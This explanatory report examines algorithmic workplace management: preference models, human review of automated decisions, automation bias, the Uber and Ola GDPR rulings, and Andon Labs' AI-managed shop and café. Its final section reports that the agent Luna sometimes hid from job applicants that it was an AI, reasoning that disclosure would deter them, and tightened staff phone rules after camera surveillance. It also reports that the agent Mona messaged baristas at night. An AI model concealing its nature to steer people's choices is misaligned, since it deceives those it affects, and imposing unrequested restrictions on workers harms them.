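The fairness models predicted 84% of the answers held back for testing, but the schedule models predicted only 56%, barely better than chance. Twenty-eight answers may be too few to estimate how much each worker cares about the five or so features they selected. A simple sum of features also can't represent a preference such as accepting Saturday work only if Sunday is free. Lee and colleagues recommend trying more flexible models. They did not use their own models to schedule a real workplace, and at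 56% accuracy a scheduler relying on them would often have given people the wrong shifts.

The process still seems to have helped workers understand what they wanted. One woman initially said she cared most about her total hours and working the same number of days each week. After the comparisons, she agreed with the model's ranking, which put working only on weekdays first and total hours second to last. Fifteen of the 25 workers preferred the learned schedule weights to the ones they had stated at the start.

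People also differed too much for one set of weights to suit everyone. Of the 18 who worked as cashiers, six liked that task most and five liked it least. One enjoyed solving customers' problems, while another found rude customers stressful. A manager in a small shop may already know each person's preferences, but a program that assigns tasks to hundreds of people has to collect them from the workers.

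*Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers* (Zhang, Boltz and colleagues, 2022) describes design sessions with 24 rideshare drivers, who wanted more than a chance to state preferences. One driver kept a pillow in the car for roadside naps. Another objected to Uber's "Quests", bonuses for completing a set number of rides, because a driver who completes 98% of the rides gets no bonus. Drivers suggested paying these bonuses in steps, or letting each driver build one from options such as longer rides or airport trips, with Uber setting the price.

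The drivers also wanted the app to remind them to eat and rest, and one proposed guaranteeing a priority ride after each break. A driver may badly want a rest but keep driving because stopping costs money, so a preference model fitted only to hours worked would wrongly suggest that the driver doesn't mind long days. A guaranteed ride would reduce the income lost by resting. Nobody has tested these ideas on a platform. The sessions also included few newcomers, since 19 of the 24 drivers had driven for over a year.

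### Rosters that use preferences

Hospitals and care homes have done more to learn what workers prefer, partly because they lose staff time when they ignore preferences. *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design* surveyed 715 nurses and midwives in the Australian state of Victoria. Over half of those who answered the question had taken personal leave because of an unmet roster request.

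Anderson, Bodur and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Helps Scheduling Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes*, tested a preference-based roster in a 391-bed care home in Toronto. Part-time nurses scored each shift they could work from 1 to 3. The program filled as many shifts as it could, then searched among the equally full rosters for the one with the highest total score. Nurses' preferences could therefore affect who worked a shift but could not reduce the number of shifts filled.

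On average, over 94% of the assigned shifts had the top score. But nurses had given most shifts that score when the researchers first collected preferences. Anderson and colleagues suspect the nurses feared that low scores would mean less work. Nursing managers helped to reassure them, but the 94% figure still can't show how far the program satisfied their real preferences. The care homes had also hoped to reduce absence, since staff had missed over 12.5% of assigned shifts in 2016, but they hadn't collected absence data systematically enough to measure any change.

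*A preference‐integrated optimization system for medical physics shift scheduling* (Rosen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that has been used for longer. Over two years, it scheduled shifts for 23 medical physicists at the University of Michigan, who make sure that radiation treatment is safe. For every half day, each physicist marked whether they were unavailable, available but reluctant, available, or keen to work. Of the 4,980 shifts the program assigned, 42% were in slots the physicist preferred, 5% were in slots they would rather have avoided, and none were in slots when they were unavailable.

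A rough comparison suggests that using the preferences made a difference. Physicists preferred about 23% of the slots they said they could work and disliked about 18%. A program that ignored these preferences would have assigned preferred and disliked shifts in similar proportions, provided it spread shifts evenly across the slots. The physicists and their managers said the new system was fairer than the old one, in which people claimed shifts first come, first served. But Rosen and colleagues did not survey satisfaction or burnout, so they can't show that better-matched shifts made anyone less exhausted. The physicists, as skilled professionals in a small department, also probably have less to fear from stating a preference than a new warehouse picker does.

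### Adding other people's future to the reward

A preference for one roster over another says little about how the worker will be doing in a year. A picker may choose the faster pace for its bonus while a shoulder slowly wears out. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, propose that an AI agent's reward should include the wellbeing it expects other people to have in the future. In simplified form, the agent maximises

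α₁ × (its own reward) + α₂ × (others' expected future reward).

The two weights, called "caring coefficients", set how much the agent considers its own task (α₁) and everyone else (α₂). The agent ignores whichever has a weight of zero.

They tested this in a simple simulation where two agents each need the same key to build a box. Every step deducts a point. With α₁ set to 1, the results were as follows.

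| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent gives almost no weight to the second, it leaves with the key, and the second can never finish. Returning the key loses the first agent one point and spares the second a loss of 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent waits while the second uses the key first, which only moves eight points between them. In the pace example, by contrast, any weight up to 0.5 left the picker at the maximum pace. A small weight on welfare can prevent harm that is cheap to avoid, such as harm from a badly placed bin, but not harm that earns the firm a lot of money.

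Another version penalises the agent for making others worse off than they were at the start but gives it no credit for making them better off. This discourages new harm, but in a warehouse where everyone is already exhausted, the agent would not be penalised for keeping them that way.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent already has estimates of what others value, each with a probability, but they don't specify where these estimates come from. Some could come from paired comparisons, but the rest would have to come from medical evidence, because a picker may not know what a given pace will do to a shoulder over ten years.

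### Accepting less and saying less

Workers may also ask for too little. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people have lowered it to fit what they think they can get. Someone who has never had a regular schedule may stop wanting one, and a model fitted to their answers will underestimate how much irregular hours harm them. Lee and colleagues suggest that many of their participants discovered their preferences during the study because shift workers rarely have any say over their schedules.

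The Minecraft experiment with AI managers shows that workers can accept a manager even when it pays them much less. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues randomly assigned 382 players to different managers. The manager rated each attempt at a task as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round, while an AI manager that applied rules based on progress through the task paid 18 cents, about 40% less, mainly because it rated almost nobody as advanced. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in motivation or perceived fairness.

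Players' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether a human manager's rating matched their own view of their skill, but much less on whether the rule-based AI's rating did. The researchers think people read less disrespect into a low rating from an impersonal system. When a human manager gave the ratings after seeing the same AI's recommendations, players again reacted to ratings that didn't match their own view. A second AI, trained on people's assessments of gameplay videos, paid only 11 cents, and both fairness and motivation fell. So players would not accept just any rating from an AI, though the two AIs also judged the work differently.

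The experiment lasted about 40 minutes, so it can't show whether preferences adapt over months or years. The players were mostly young men, and they couldn't compare their pay with one another's. But the experiment does show that workers' acceptance is poor evidence that they have lost nothing.

People may also do the opposite, objecting to something in a survey and then putting up with it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes such a gap between people's strong disapproval of replacing human managers with AI and their experience of AI managers. The pay experiment gives a reason to doubt any firm that cites people's behaviour as proof that their objections weren't serious.

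Some workers know what they want but hide it from whoever controls their pay. The Toronto nurses may have done so when they gave top scores to most shifts. Drivers in the design sessions thought that platforms already used their data against them. Such fears are reasonable if the employer stores preferences alongside other judgements about a worker. *StaffPro* (Maritan, 2025) describes a language-model agent that infers workers' skills and preferences from feedback and uses both to assign tasks. It has worked in a simulated consulting firm. Maritan notes that companies use data on workers' skills to decide promotions. A consultant who knows that the same profile records skills and preferences may not disclose a "strong aversion" to an important client.

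A tool that infers preferences without asking also takes a choice away from the worker. IFOW argues that this reduces autonomy even if the prediction is correct.

### How wrong the model can be

In the pace example, harm to the more vulnerable pickers is 0.01 × (r − 200)² dollars a shift at a pace of r picks an hour. Suppose they hide some of their exhaustion, so the model estimates only a fraction k of this harm. The model correctly estimates the harm to the sturdier pickers, who make up the other half of the workforce. The program gives estimated harm its full weight, so it sets the vulnerable pickers' pace at 200 + 50/k, up to the ceiling of 400.

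| Rule | Sturdier: pace and net gain | More vulnerable: pace and net gain | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cap | 280, $64 | 280, $16 | $40 |
| Model, all harm counted | 400, $100 | 250, $25 | $62.50 |
| Model, half counted | 400, $100 | 300, $0 | $50 |
| Model, 43% counted | 400, $100 | 317, −$20 | $40 |
| Model, 25% counted | 400, $100 | 400, −$200 | −$50 |

A model that detects only half the harm to vulnerable pickers still does better on average than the single cap, at $50 compared with $40. If it detects less than about 43% of the harm, the cap does better. If it detects 25%, the result is as bad as having neither a model nor a cap below 400.

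When the model counts half the harm, a vulnerable picker suffers $100 of harm a shift, compared with $64 under the cap. The sturdier pickers' faster work offsets this harm in the average across all pickers, but it doesn't help those who are hurt. Vulnerable pickers are worse off than under the cap whenever the model counts less than 62.5% of their harm, so a firm should require far better accuracy than the average suggests.

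Overestimating harm is safer than underestimating it. If the model estimated the harm to vulnerable pickers at double its true level, the program would set their pace at 225 and lose about $6 of net gain per picker, compared with $25 if it estimated the harm at half. But if the firm always believes complaints, workers have a reason to exaggerate. A sturdier picker on a fixed hourly wage who passed as vulnerable would work at 250 instead of 400. Each shift, the firm would lose $150 of output and the picker would avoid about $94 of harm, so the net gain would fall by about $56.

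The warehouse could also keep the cap of 280 and use the model only to slow people down further. Underestimates could then never make the result worse than the cap alone. But even a perfect model would raise the average only from $40 to $44.50, because the cap would still hold the sturdier pickers below their ideal pace.

### When workers disagree

Even with an accurate model of every worker's preferences, a roster can't give everyone Sunday off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate ways to handle such conflicts with agents who share a doll and have to walk to wherever the last one left it. An agent that maximises the average leaves it close to most of the others. One that considers the worst case leaves it where the longest walk is as short as possible. One that avoids making anybody worse off doesn't move it.

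Suppose nine packers would each gain $20 from switching to four ten-hour days, while a tenth, who has a bad back, would lose $150. Under a rule that maximizes the average, the firm would make the switch, because the total rises by $30. Under a rule that protects the worst-off packer, it would not. The firm should first check whether the tenth packer can keep shorter days while the others switch. If everyone must have the same shifts, the case for keeping the current ones is strong, because switching could damage the tenth packer's health, while the others would only miss out on a convenience.

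For ordinary preferences, taking turns may be fairer than maximising total satisfaction. A program that maximises the total might give every unpopular shift to the most easygoing person. All three scheduling managers interviewed by Lee and colleagues favoured rotating whose preferences came first, and would rather satisfy everyone equally than please some people much more than others.

The workers mostly wanted shifts to go to reliable and productive colleagues, then to those in need. They gave little weight to seniority, though full-time workers valued it more than part-time workers did. But in Toronto, long-standing rules gave senior nurses priority. Before coding these rules, Anderson and colleagues had to resolve staff disagreements about what the rules meant. Workers in different places may reasonably choose different rules, so a vendor shouldn't build the same rules into every copy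 of its software.

Some preferences also depend on what other people choose. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018) describes an auction in which nurses bid for shifts, saw the results and adjusted their bids. They needed several rounds because each nurse's preferences changed with those of the others. A nurse might accept a night shift only if a friend was working too, and a model fitted to each person separately would miss this.

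A tool's designers decide whose views it can learn. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025) describes a Japanese scheduler that its developers improved by asking a ward's head nurse which parts of a draft roster were unacceptable or unnatural. This is a sensible way to capture a manager's experience, but the head nurse may not know what the staff prefer. IFOW also warns that a tool may collect workers' views on tasks when they care about the pattern of shifts.

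### How to audit learned preferences

To test whether workers hide complaints, an auditor can ask the same questions through two channels. A union or university would survey a random half of the workforce confidentially, and the other half would answer through the employer's tool. If 40% of the first group said the pace was too fast but only 10% of the second group did, the model would be learning from the answers of workers who were afraid to complain. The employer should see only totals for large groups. In Toronto, some groups of part-time nurses had just three members, so even an average could have revealed who complained.

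The auditor should then check the model's errors for each group of workers, such as night staff, part-timers and people with past injuries. A model that predicts 84% of answers correctly for nine tenths of the workforce and 50% for the rest is still right about 81% of the time overall. The auditor should also check whether the model tends to underestimate harm, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. This check should compare predictions with the confidential answers, because a model can perfectly predict what people tell their employer and still be wrong about what they want.

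Data that workers collect themselves can reveal similar differences. In *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) used records from 140 gig workers to audit an app that had changed how it calculated pay. Average pay per order had risen, but almost half of the workers had received an unannounced pay cut.

An accurate model of workers' preferences helps them only if the scheduler uses it. To check this, the auditor can run a copy of the scheduler with one worker's answers reversed and count how many shifts change. The auditor can also measure how much weight the scheduler gives to welfare. In the shop, Ana minds working Sunday $50 more than Ben does. The auditor can gradually raise Ana's expected sales in the copy until she gets the shift. If that happens when her expected sales are $50 higher than Ben's, welfare has full weight, and if it happens at $5, welfare has only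 a tenth of that. The auditor should also check whether people who report strong dislikes go on to get fewer hours or lower ratings than similar colleagues.

People with adaptive preferences have come to expect little, so they will honestly say they are content even when their answers are confidential. The auditor therefore also needs to ask about sleep, pain and missed family events, because those answers depend less on expectations. A firm could also let a random group of workers try a better schedule for two months, then ask everyone to compare it with the old one. If those who tried it valued it much more than their colleagues did, the original answers probably understated what workers were missing, though some people may simply prefer whatever schedule they have now.

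## Passing decisions to a human

A cap doesn't adjust for a picker who hurt a wrist at the weekend, and a preference model can't adjust for the injury if nobody has recorded it. Escalation sends such cases to a human reviewer, but it helps only if the right cases reach the reviewer and the reviewer corrects enough of them.

### What triggers a review

A person should review a decision when a mistake would be severe, when the software is uncertain, or when the worker objects. Closing a driver's account, for example, ends the driver's income from that platform, so it needs review however high the software's confidence score is. The software may be uncertain because a picker's records look unlike anything in its training data. An objection should lead to a review even if the confidence score is high, because it often brings in a fact the software didn't have, like the injured wrist. Workers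 will object only if doing so doesn't lower their rating.

The reviewer needs to see the records behind the decision, the worker's own account, and how each possible change would affect both the worker and output. The reviewer must also be able to undo the decision's consequences. Suppose a picker's rest break was logged as idle time, which led to a low rating and a warning. If the reviewer can withdraw only the warning, the low rating stands and the picker still gets last choice of shifts.

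Reviews take time, so a firm can't escalate everything. A case is worth escalating if

p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that the software is wrong, q is the chance that the reviewer corrects the mistake, L is the loss that a correction avoids, and c is the cost of the review. Uncertainty and objections raise p, while severity raises L.

Suppose that wrongly closing an account costs a driver $2,000, the software is wrong 2% of the time, and a reviewer would correct half of its mistakes. Review then saves drivers an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $20 a case, which justifies a $10 review. If a badly chosen route costs the driver only $5, the same review isn't worthwhile even if the software is wrong half the time.

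### Reviewing a picker's pace

In the pace example, a model that detected only half the harm to vulnerable pickers set them 300 picks an hour when 250 would have been right. Correcting this raises the net gain by $25 a shift. Suppose that half of the workers the program flags have this problem, that 300 is right for the other half, and that a review costs $10. (These figures are also invented.)

If a correction lasts one shift, a review is worth 0.5 × q × $25, or $12.50 × q, so the reviewer must act on more than 80% of the warranted cases for the review to be worth more than it costs. If the correction lasts 20 shifts, it avoids a loss of $500, and the reviewer needs to act on only more than 4%. A firm can therefore gain more by making corrections last than by finding a better reviewer.

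The rule leaves out the harm a reviewer can do by changing correct decisions. For the pickers who should work at 300, a cut to 250 lowers the net gain by $12.50 a shift. A reviewer who slowed these pickers more than twice as often as the ones who needed to be slowed would do more harm than good, even if reviews were free.

The firm could also slow every flagged picker to 250 without a review. Half would gain $25 and half would lose $12.50, for an average gain of $6.25 a shift. Over a single shift, that is more than the $2.50 that even a perfect reviewer would gain after the $10 cost of the review. Over 20 shifts, review does better if the reviewer corrects more than 54% of the mistakes and never slows anyone wrongly. A sensible program would slow flagged pickers immediately and let the reviewer restore the faster pace where it is safe.

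### Training a system to defer

The simplest way to automate escalation is to send a human reviewer any case where the software's confidence falls below a threshold. But the reviewer may find those cases just as hard. Suppose the software sets the wrong pace for 30% of new workers and 20% of workers returning from an injury. A reviewer who knows nothing about the new workers would set the wrong pace for 28% of them, but could talk to the returning workers and get the pace wrong for only 5%. A confidence threshold would send the new workers to the reviewer first, although the returning workers would benefit far more from the review.

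Learning to defer is a way of training software to account for the reviewer's strengths. Engineers need many past cases, each with the software's decision, the reviewer's decision and the right answer. They use these to fit a second model that predicts how much the reviewer would improve on the software's decision in a new case. The system passes the case to the reviewer if the predicted improvement is large enough to justify the review. Engineers can also train both models together, so that the software's original model is fitted mainly to the cases it will keep.

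The right answer for each case is the hardest part of the training data to obtain, because harm such as a shoulder injury may take years to appear. If engineers use the reviewer's decisions as the right answers instead, the system will learn that the reviewer never makes mistakes. Engineers also need the reviewer to judge some randomly chosen cases, since otherwise they can't know how the reviewer would have handled the cases the system decided itself. A model trained on a reviewer who had 15 minutes per case will overestimate the same person's accuracy when they have only three minutes.

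### How well people correct software

Most recent experiments on human review concern hiring. They test whether people with the power to correct a flawed recommendation do so, though not how well a reviewer would judge a picker's pace.

The best randomised evidence comes from Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game that measured trustworthiness, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well. Some professionals had no AI advice, and others had advice from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that strongly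 favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told them which model they had.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI they had slightly favoured women. They discriminated against women when they used the generic model, and the gender gap disappeared when they used the fair one. Yet even when a model gave the applicant it recommended a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. People can therefore reject many of a model's recommendations and still be influenced by its bias.

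In Wilson, Sim and colleagues' *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), people followed the advice much more closely. The 528 participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for each job. They chose white and non-white candidates equally often when the AI advice was neutral or absent. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. The recommendations sometimes influenced even participants who thought the advice was poor.

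Real recruiters with more time and freedom have done better. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters could look at an AI's suggestions before searching the database themselves. They measured the ratio of women's selection rate to men's, so a value below 1 means women were selected less often. In searches where recruiters looked at the suggestions, the ratio was 0.71 among the AI's top candidates, 0.79 among those the recruiters contacted from its list, and 0.88 among those they then found by hand.

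Recruiters chose when to use the suggestions and may have used them more for easier jobs, which could explain part of the advantage over searches without AI, where the ratio was 0.81. But the improvement from the AI's list to the candidates contacted from it occurred within the same searches. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and genders, which protected the recruiters from some of their biases. The recruiters were also responsible for the final list and could add people the AI had missed, whereas Wilson's participants had to choose from five résumés.

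### Work credited to an "AI employee"

How a firm describes its software may also affect how carefully people check its output. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to find errors in five budgets or job descriptions. The researchers randomly attributed the same drafts to an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

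Crediting the work to an AI employee instead of a tool had no significant effect across all 813 managers in the analysis. But among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, it lowered a combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms from 0.44 to about 0.37, a fall of 16%. These managers also assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents, and the AI system about 8 points more. In an initial survey, 23% of managers said their firms listed AI agents on their organisation charts.

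The group probably had fewer than 200 members spread over three labels, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Firms that put AI on their organization charts are also unusual in other ways, although Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided the managers by firm size, industry or use of AI. Checking a budget also differs from deciding whether a picker is exhausted. Still, a firm loses nothing by calling scheduling software a tool. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles recommends making a named person responsible for each agent's work.

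The same managers' requests for another review rose by 22 percentage points, from 50%, even though unnecessary requests cost them money. When a second review was free, 98% of managers in the comparison group asked for one. If a firm adds a second reviewer, each reviewer may therefore rely on the other.

### Automation bias, overload and targets

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are good reasons to doubt it. Explanations may not correct it. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it. The software could show the reviewer the picker's records and ask what pace would be suitable before showing its recommendation, so that the reviewer has something to compare it with.

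Better software can make reviewers less attentive, because they rarely find anything wrong. Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI. The study's term for this is "falling asleep at the wheel". People may also trust a system more because somebody is supposed to be checking it. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes a study in which human monitoring increased the use of automated decisions but made them less accurate.

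Overload has a similar effect. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites evidence that people check AI less when their workload is high, just when its errors need more scrutiny. At Jobindex, the ratio of women to men varied from month to month, and Kaya and Bogers think this was partly because recruiters had to spend less time on each job in busy periods.

A $10 review could be 15 minutes of a supervisor's time at $40 an hour, which allows 32 reviews in an eight-hour day. If half the cases contain a mistake and the supervisor corrects 60% of those mistakes, that makes about ten corrections a day. With 160 cases a day instead, the supervisor would have three minutes for each. If the correction rate then fell to 10%, the supervisor would make only eight corrections, despite reviewing five times as many cases. When reviewers are scarce, the program should rank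 cases by the expected benefit of a review and stop sending them when the reviewers' time runs out.

Even an alert reviewer with plenty of time may have a reason to leave a mistake uncorrected. Slowing a vulnerable picker from 300 to 250 loses $50 of output a shift and prevents $75 of harm, but a manager whose bonus depends on output sees only the $50 loss. If the firm pays for a fifth of the harm, it saves $15 and is still $35 worse off, so a program that applied the escalation rule only to the firm's profit would never send the decision for review. The rule protects workers only if L includes their losses in full.

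This pressure can come from an employer's guidelines as well as from personal bonuses. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, professionals who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A firm could tell its managers to put safety first. It could also lower their targets by the amount of output lost to approved corrections.

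### The Uber and Ola rulings

European law already requires a human for some decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people not to have software alone make decisions about them that have legal or similarly serious consequences. Where the law makes an exception, they can generally still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that, under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

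The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test on 4 April 2023 in three cases that drivers brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing platform. In one of them, Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told the court that software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required these employees to consider facts besides the software's findings.

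For three of the drivers, the court concluded that the decisions were nonetheless fully automated. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the result, and there was no evidence that it had contacted these drivers or let them respond. The employees worked in Kraków, while the drivers were based mainly in Britain. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber failed to show that the employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had also left the employees' qualifications unclear, according to TaxiPoint.

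The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which the court considered enough to make real human involvement plausible. An interviewer can still reach the wrong conclusion, but the driver can at least explain a suspicious detour, for example by mentioning a road closure. Article 22 is about whether a person took a real part in the decision, not how well they decided.

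The Ola case concerned information about the software, including a fraud probability score, an "earnings profile" and the allocation of trips. The court ordered Ola to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge the decisions. Ola and Uber both argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but the court said this could not justify withholding everything. WageIndicator's summary of the Ola ruling records the same principle that human monitoring must be meaningful and not a token act, though it does not describe a review team like Uber's.

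The rulings have a drawback for workers, because the court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. A company that adds a genuine reviewer might then have to explain less to the worker, who needs an explanation to persuade the reviewer. Firms should explain the software's part in a decision whether or not a human approved it.

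The drivers won in court but did not immediately get their information. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

The Dutch data protection authority imposed a far larger penalty in August 2026, when it fined Uber €825 million over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The authority found no human involvement when software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case. Uber is appealing. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers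 in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

Article 22 may change. A European Commission proposal from November 2025 would make clear that a company may sometimes fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it, according to PPC Land (2026).

### When the employer caused the harm

The best reviewer depends on what caused the problem. A line manager can fix a scanning error in minutes, but may have no power to change a target set by head office that is wearing out every picker on the line.

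The system should refer a picker's injured wrist to the line manager first, because the manager knows the picker and can usually slow the work before the shift ends. The main weakness of this route is that the manager has targets to meet. Some workers will also hesitate to tell the person who writes their evaluation that they can't keep up.

A safety committee of workers and managers meets less often, but it can notice that 40 pickers have made the same complaint and ask whether the target is to blame. It needs the power to suspend a target, or it can only advise. Amazon's Soteria team could only make proposals, and senior leaders rejected the main ones.

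Union representatives don't owe their position to the employer, and they can take a dispute to arbitration or bargain over the target. But they usually can't change today's pace themselves, and many workplaces have no union. A picker may not want a representative to see medical details, so the software should get the picker's permission before sharing them.

A regulator can compel an unwilling employer to act, but only where the law prohibits the harm, and the process may take years. The French regulator received the complaint that led to Uber's €825 million fine in 2020 and reached its decision in 2026. Drivers who had lost their income would have had to find other work long before then.

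These routes work best together. A picker's objection could go to the line manager, who would have one shift to answer, and the program could slow the pace in the meantime. If the manager refused or didn't answer, the case would go to the committee. The union would receive anonymous totals of accepted and rejected objections, and anyone could still complain directly to the regulator. A collective agreement or a law should fix the route, because the employer configures the software and could otherwise have it send every complaint back to the manager who caused it. The EU has separate rules on human review for platform workers.

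### How to audit escalation

Walter (2023) argues that firms should use human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. An auditor can test whether they do by planting invented cases with known answers among the real ones. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests but not which ones, and the system should discard the results before they affect anyone. Some of the planted decisions must be correct, or a reviewer who reversed every decision would get a perfect score.

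How many mistakes the firm should plant depends on what it needs to prove. If a reviewer corrects 12 of 20 planted mistakes, the reviewer's true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. That is ample evidence that review is worthwhile if each correction lasts 20 shifts, but not if it lasts only one.

Planted cases can also show whether targets influence reviewers. The auditor could plant equal numbers of settings that are too fast and too slow for the worker, and make both kinds of error equally easy to spot. A reviewer who corrects 80% of the slow settings but only 20% of the fast ones is probably protecting output.

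The system logs how long each review takes. If a file takes four minutes to read and half the approvals come within 30 seconds, the reviewer can't be reading those files. Reviews that get shorter towards the end of a shift suggest overload. A long review is weaker evidence that the reviewer read the file, since they may have left it open while doing something else.

Reversal rates are hard to interpret on their own. A reviewer who reverses 1% of decisions may be checking excellent software or approving nearly everything without looking. Planted cases help distinguish the two. Suppose a reviewer correctly reverses 5% of real decisions and catches half of the planted mistakes. If the planted mistakes are about as easy to spot as real ones, the software is probably wrong about 10% of the time, and the reviewer misses half of its mistakes. A high reversal rate doesn't prove that review is good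 either, since the professionals who ignored much of the AI's advice still absorbed its bias.

The auditor should also review a random sample of decisions that the software never escalated. A firm can make its reviewers look thorough by sending them only a few obvious mistakes and letting the software decide the difficult cases.

Finally, the auditor has to find out what happened to the workers. The auditor can use scan records to check whether a picker's pace fell after a correction and stayed down. If the program restores its old setting the next morning, a correction that the firm expected to last 20 shifts lasts only one, and the reviewer needs to catch 80% of mistakes instead of 4%. As with learned preferences, the auditor should check whether workers who spoke up were treated worse afterwards. For minor decisions, the firm could randomly choose which borderline cases get a review, then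 ask the workers in both groups about pain and exhaustion a few months later.

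## Language-model agents as supervisors

A scheduling program sends a case to a human reviewer when the case meets a condition in its code. A language-model supervisor usually has to recognise for itself which cases need a human, and to keep track of the rules that apply. In 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that looks for failures in AI agents, put agents in charge of a shop and a café with real staff and told them to make a profit. One agent recommended dismissing a worker.

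### A shop and a café with AI managers

Andon Labs began by having AI agents run vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. Another Andon agent, Bengt, hired a gig worker before the company gave an agent permanent staff.

The shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models. It chose the stock, prices and opening hours, hired the staff, and monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. The staff legally work for Andon with guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026), so their wages don't depend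 on the agent's decisions.

Luna offered some applicants a job after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always tell them that it was an AI unless they asked, and its stated reason was that disclosing this would put good candidates off before they had read about the role. That argument is sound if the aim is to fill the job, but it leaves out the applicants' interest in knowing who their boss will be, which is the information Luna expected to change their minds.

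Luna can also examine still images from a camera in the shop. It detected an employee using a phone during a very quiet hour and then tightened the handbook's phone rules. Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said this felt dystopian. The shop probably gained little from the new rule, since there was hardly anyone to serve, while the staff lost a harmless way to pass the time.

In Stockholm, an agent called Mona runs a café for Andon. It set good pay, but it also messaged baristas at night, forgot their leave requests and asked them to pay for purchases themselves. A worker can be well paid and still lose sleep, a planned day off or the use of their own money for a week. Mona's faults seem to have come more from poor organisation than from any attempt to save money at the baristas' expense, because an agent trying to do that would have started with their wages.

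Luna's workers disagree about it. One told Pirate Wires that the job was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". Another, Felix Carson, found the arrangement sickening but needed the work, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026). Carson's answer is a reason not to treat staying in a job as approval of the manager. So is the Minecraft experiment, in which players accepted low pay from an AI without losing motivation.

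### The dismissal at Andon Market

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone. TechFeed reports that under the handbook's rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. One worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, and opened the shop 68 minutes late on a day when no one else was on shift. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The worker had also bought snacks with the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

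If none of the late arrivals had an excuse, a program with the handbook's rule in its code would have issued a warning after about four shifts and a dismissal soon afterwards. Luna issued neither, because the handbook was no longer in its working memory. Andon wrote in a post on 14 August 2026 that "we had to remind her to act" (quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator*, 2026).

An Andon employee first asked Luna to find the handbook, reread it and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna proposed a formal warning, according to IT之家's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of TIME's report. Andon's team replied that they had already spoken to the worker formally several times, without effect. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon reviewed and carried out.

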